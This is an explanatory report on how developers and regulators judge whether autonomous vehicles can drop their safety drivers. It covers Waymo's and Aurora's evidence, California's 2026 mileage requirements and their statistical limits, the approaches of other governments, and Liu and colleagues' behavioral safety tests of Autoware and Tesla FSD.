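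Starting with a small driverless fleet limits the harm if the decision to remove the driver is wrong. Waymo could expect about half a contact in its first 74,000 driverless miles, based on the rate its simulations implied. If the true rate had been ten times as high, it could have expected five or six, enough to alert the company while the fleet was still small.

Waymo has published a newer approach to deciding whether its system is free of unreasonable risk. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, explain that the approach sorts hazards by whether they arise from the system's architecture, its driving behavior or its operation in service. They object that outsiders still cannot see most details of the tests that Waymo and other developers use.

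### Safety cases and Aurora's trucks

Developers increasingly organize their evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, describes how to write one. The developer states specific goals and supports each with arguments and evidence, but the standard doesn't prescribe a design process.

A good safety case makes it easier to see which evidence each claim depends on. A claim that the car can stop after a brake fault might rest on track tests, while a claim about its crash rate might rest on simulated takeovers. If a reviewer then finds that the simulated drivers react too quickly, this undermines the crash-rate claim but does not affect the braking claim.

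Aurora's safety case for its driverless trucks starts from the claim that they are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. It supports this with narrower claims, including that the system drives proficiently and remains safe when something fails. According to Liu and colleagues, Aurora's work on driving behavior draws on two established branches of automotive safety, one dealing with malfunctions and the other with systems that work as designed but cannot handle a situation.

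Aurora declared its safety case complete for its route between Dallas and Houston in April 2025 and soon began driverless deliveries. By then, its trucks had hauled customers' freight for about 3 million supervised miles. Within weeks, Aurora put an observer in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, which was concerned about prototype parts. Aurora said its system did not need the observer.

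Miles that Aurora's trucks drive with an observer on board are hard to classify. They count as driverless if Aurora does not expect the observer to step in, but an observer who can reach the steering wheel and brakes would almost certainly intervene if the truck drifted toward a barrier. To use these miles as evidence of how the truck drives alone, Aurora would have to show that the observers did not intervene.

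By early 2026 Aurora had reported about 250,000 driverless miles. Even if observers never helped and nobody was hurt, those miles would show with 95 percent confidence only that the trucks have fewer than 12 injury crashes per million miles. The case for removing the driver therefore still depended mainly on the evidence Aurora had gathered before launch.

### California's mileage requirements

Under rules adopted on April 28, 2026, a company in California must test for a minimum distance with a safety driver, and then for a minimum distance without one, before it can apply for a deployment permit, according to the law firm Covington's guide *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Robotaxi companies must also meet requirements set by the state's Public Utilities Commission.

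The minimums below apply to vehicles that will operate without a driver. They come from the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Heavy trucks are those rated at 10,001 pounds or more.

| Before a company may | Light vehicle | Heavy truck |
|---|---|---|
| Test without a driver | 50,000 supervised miles | 500,000 supervised miles, at least 100,000 of them in California |
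| Deploy without a driver | 50,000 driverless miles | 500,000 driverless miles, at least 100,000 of them in California |
| Make a major change to driverless testing | 25,000 supervised miles | 250,000 supervised miles, at least 50,000 of them in California |
| Make a major change to a deployed service | 25,000 miles of either kind | 250,000 miles of either kind, including 50,000 driverless miles in California |

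Low-speed vehicles, which cannot exceed 25 mph, need only 10,000 miles at each step.

The rules do not require these miles to be free of crashes. A company covers the distance and then submits its crash reports and other data for the DMV to assess. Requiring no crashes over the minimum distance would still be a very weak statistical test. As calculated earlier, 50,000 driverless miles without an injury crash show only that the injury-crash rate is below 60 per million miles. The same record with safety drivers shows far less. If they miss 1 percent of dangerous errors, it is consistent with a system that would cause an injury crash about every 170 miles on its own.

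The truck requirement is ten times as long, but meeting it also proves little about deaths. Driving 500,000 driverless miles without a death would show only that the death rate is below 6 per million miles, about 550 times the American rate that RAND used.

The thresholds make more sense as a minimum amount of experience. At 25 mph, 50,000 miles takes 2,000 hours, or five weeks for ten cars that each drive 40 hours a week. Over that distance, a situation that arises once every 10,000 miles would come up five times on average, and the chance of never encountering it is less than 1 percent. The developer can therefore expect to encounter common local problems while a human is there to correct the car, but probably not a situation that arises once in a million miles.

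Companies must test throughout the operating domain, so they cannot collect every mile in a quiet suburb and then launch downtown. But the rules do not specify how to divide the miles, so a company could do most of its testing on the easiest streets. Test miles also help only if the developer learns from them. Uber's cars had driven more than 11 times California's minimum mileage on the Tempe route before the fatal crash there.

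The driverless testing stage gives the DMV a chance to catch a very bad system before its fleet expands. A fleet with ten times the human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles would have an 85 percent chance of at least one injury crash in 50,000 miles. A fleet that only matched the benchmark would have a 17 percent chance, so one crash would warrant an investigation but would not prove that the system is very bad. Raising the minimum to 0.8 million miles would allow a proper test of the injury rate, but the public would share the road with an unproven fleet for 16 times the distance.

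### New conditions and new software

A company must submit a new application if it changes the automation level, type of road, geographic area, days or hours of operation, restricted conditions or vehicle model, or raises the maximum speed by more than 15 mph.

The California DMV explained that before a company expands a driverless test program, it must complete the additional miles with a safety driver. For a deployed light-vehicle service, miles with or without a safety driver count. With the DMV's approval, a company could open a driverless service in a new city after only 25,000 supervised miles there. That seems reasonable for Waymo, which has a long driverless record elsewhere, but the same minimum applies to a company that has only just completed its first 50,000 driverless miles.

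Companies must identify the software version in each test vehicle when they apply for a testing permit, but a software update does not by itself require more test miles. A car can therefore meet the mileage requirement with one version of the software and carry passengers with another. Requiring 25,000 miles for every update would delay safety fixes, and that distance would still be too short to detect most increases in serious crashes.

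### What the DMV reviews besides miles

California requires a safety case, which must supply much of the evidence that miles cannot. It must cover 14 areas, including testing, maintenance, cybersecurity and crash response. Four apply only to driverless testing and deployment: the operating domain, remote operations, dealings with first responders, and misuse by passengers or owners.

The California DMV drew these areas from the best practices of AVSC, the industry consortium. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) describes the approach as one that "preserves the self-certification model". Companies must describe their evidence but need not submit all of it, because the DMV thought it might be too technical and voluminous. The agency can ask for more information and consult outside experts, and would struggle to judge a prediction such as Waymo's simulated crash rate without doing so.

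Before approving deployment, the DMV must be satisfied that the company's testing shows no unreasonable risk of an accident, death or injury. Covington notes that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk" and give the agency substantial discretion. The DMV can therefore reject a company that has completed the required distance but driven badly. However, the public cannot learn from a permit what crash rate the agency considered acceptable.

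The DMV's rules are stricter for remote drivers than for remote assistants. Remote drivers need individual permits and driving records similar to those of safety drivers. Remote assistants need training for each type of request and a valid driver's license, but the rule does not explicitly require an American license. The DMV dropped a plan to give assistants individual permits because the automated system keeps control of the car and because they often change jobs.

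A company must also describe how it sets the number of remote assistants on duty, what triggers a request for help, and the average and longest signal delays. This should help the DMV judge whether remote help will keep up as a fleet grows. But the description does not have to include how often cars send these requests, which all seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey.

The DMV can reverse the decision to remove the driver by ordering a company to put a test driver or other support staff back in its vehicles. It can also restrict the company's fleet size, area or hours, and it can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. These powers allow a more limited response than the suspension of driverless permits that Cruise received in 2023. They matter because there is so little evidence before launch.

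### Whether other governments count miles

The US government has no comparable approval process based on miles. NHTSA encourages companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments but, as Covington notes, neither approves nor comments on them. Under its Standing General Order, the agency collects crash reports but not the mileage needed to calculate crash rates.

For driving on its roads, California requires companies to send the DMV their federal crash reports and separate mileage reports. They must keep reporting crashes even if NHTSA withdraws its federal reporting order. These records should make it possible to calculate supervised and driverless crash rates, provided the DMV matches each crash to the right miles. Chen and Shladover's trouble with Cruise's mileage shows how easily mismatched records can distort these rates.

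Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard of performance and does not require a number of supervised or driverless miles. The safety principles under the act must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than matching the average driver but, like Goodall's "model driver", harder to measure.

The United Nations' draft regulation on automated driving takes a similar approach. Manufacturers would have to show that they manage safety properly, present a safety case, pass tests and monitor their vehicles in service. The draft does not require a fixed number of safety-driver or driverless miles for approval.

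China's 2021 national trial rules set a low minimum for road testing. They require 240 hours or 1,000 kilometers (about 620 miles) of testing in an area before demonstration services can begin there, with no crash for which the test vehicle was responsible. Cities add their own stages. Beijing, for example, had companies move the safety employee from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, then to the back, and finally out of the car. The middle stages resemble driving with a safety monitor, so classifying miles only as supervised or driverless would obscure how much help was available.

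### Testing behavior instead of counting miles

In October 2026, a team led by Henry Liu, the Michigan professor who had complained that Waymo's record lacked independent analysis, published an alternative. Under their proposal, a third party would test each system in two ways without needing to know how its software works. One test covers specific driving skills, much like a human driving test. The other estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic.

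Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried both tests on Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, and reported the results in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. The skills test had 14 tasks, each with cases of different difficulty. For the cut-in task, for example, they used 11,701 real cases of a car moving into another car's lane, and graded the danger by how hard the following car had to brake. They left out cases that required harder braking than any human in the data had managed.

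The system attempted each case three times in simulation, and a single collision meant failing the task. It passed six tasks, including stopping at red lights and yielding to pedestrians at crosswalks. It failed these eight:

| Task | Tests that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 79 percent |
| Oncoming vehicle entering the system's lane | 71 percent |
| Another vehicle turning left | 56 percent |
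| Another vehicle entering a roundabout | 46 percent |
| Making a right turn | 32 percent |
| Entering a roundabout | 7 percent |
| Another vehicle turning right | 3 percent |
| Making an unprotected left turn | 3 percent |

The second test put the system in a simulated version of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, with traffic that behaved like human drivers. The simulated humans had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. Because dangerous events are rare at that rate, the researchers made other vehicles behave dangerously more often and then corrected for it. If a simulator makes a certain maneuver 100 times as common as on real roads, each crash that follows from it counts as one hundredth of a crash. In general, the estimated chance of a crash per trip is

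(1/N) × Σ I(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where N is the number of simulated trips and the sum runs over all of them. I(x) is 1 if trip x ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability of that trip in normal traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the more dangerous simulation.

Over about 3,500 laps, the system had an estimated 3,010 crashes per million miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The test also revealed faults the researchers had not been looking for. In one roundabout, the system replanned its path around another car and then got stuck. The developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

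The team also tested a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of FSD on the real track. In five tests, a robotic platform carrying a dummy vehicle turned left across the car's path, and in five others, another platform carried a dummy child into the road. The Tesla avoided a collision in all ten tests, at about 20 mph. This is encouraging, but ten successes show with 95 percent confidence only that the car would fail in fewer than 26 percent of similar cases.

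These track tests let researchers see what the system does by itself. The platforms are low and strong enough for a car to drive over, so nobody has to take over to prevent an injury, as a safety driver may have to during supervised miles. A regulator could require the tests before the first driverless mile.

The estimated crash rate calls for more caution. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users instead of making it detect them, so the estimate excludes perception errors. The simulation covered only streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and good weather. Its simulated drivers may also react to an automated car differently from real people.

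Liu and colleagues did not test a robotaxi, and they acknowledge that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's. Their results therefore demonstrate a way to find dangerous behavior before launch, but they do not show whether any company operating today was right to remove its drivers.
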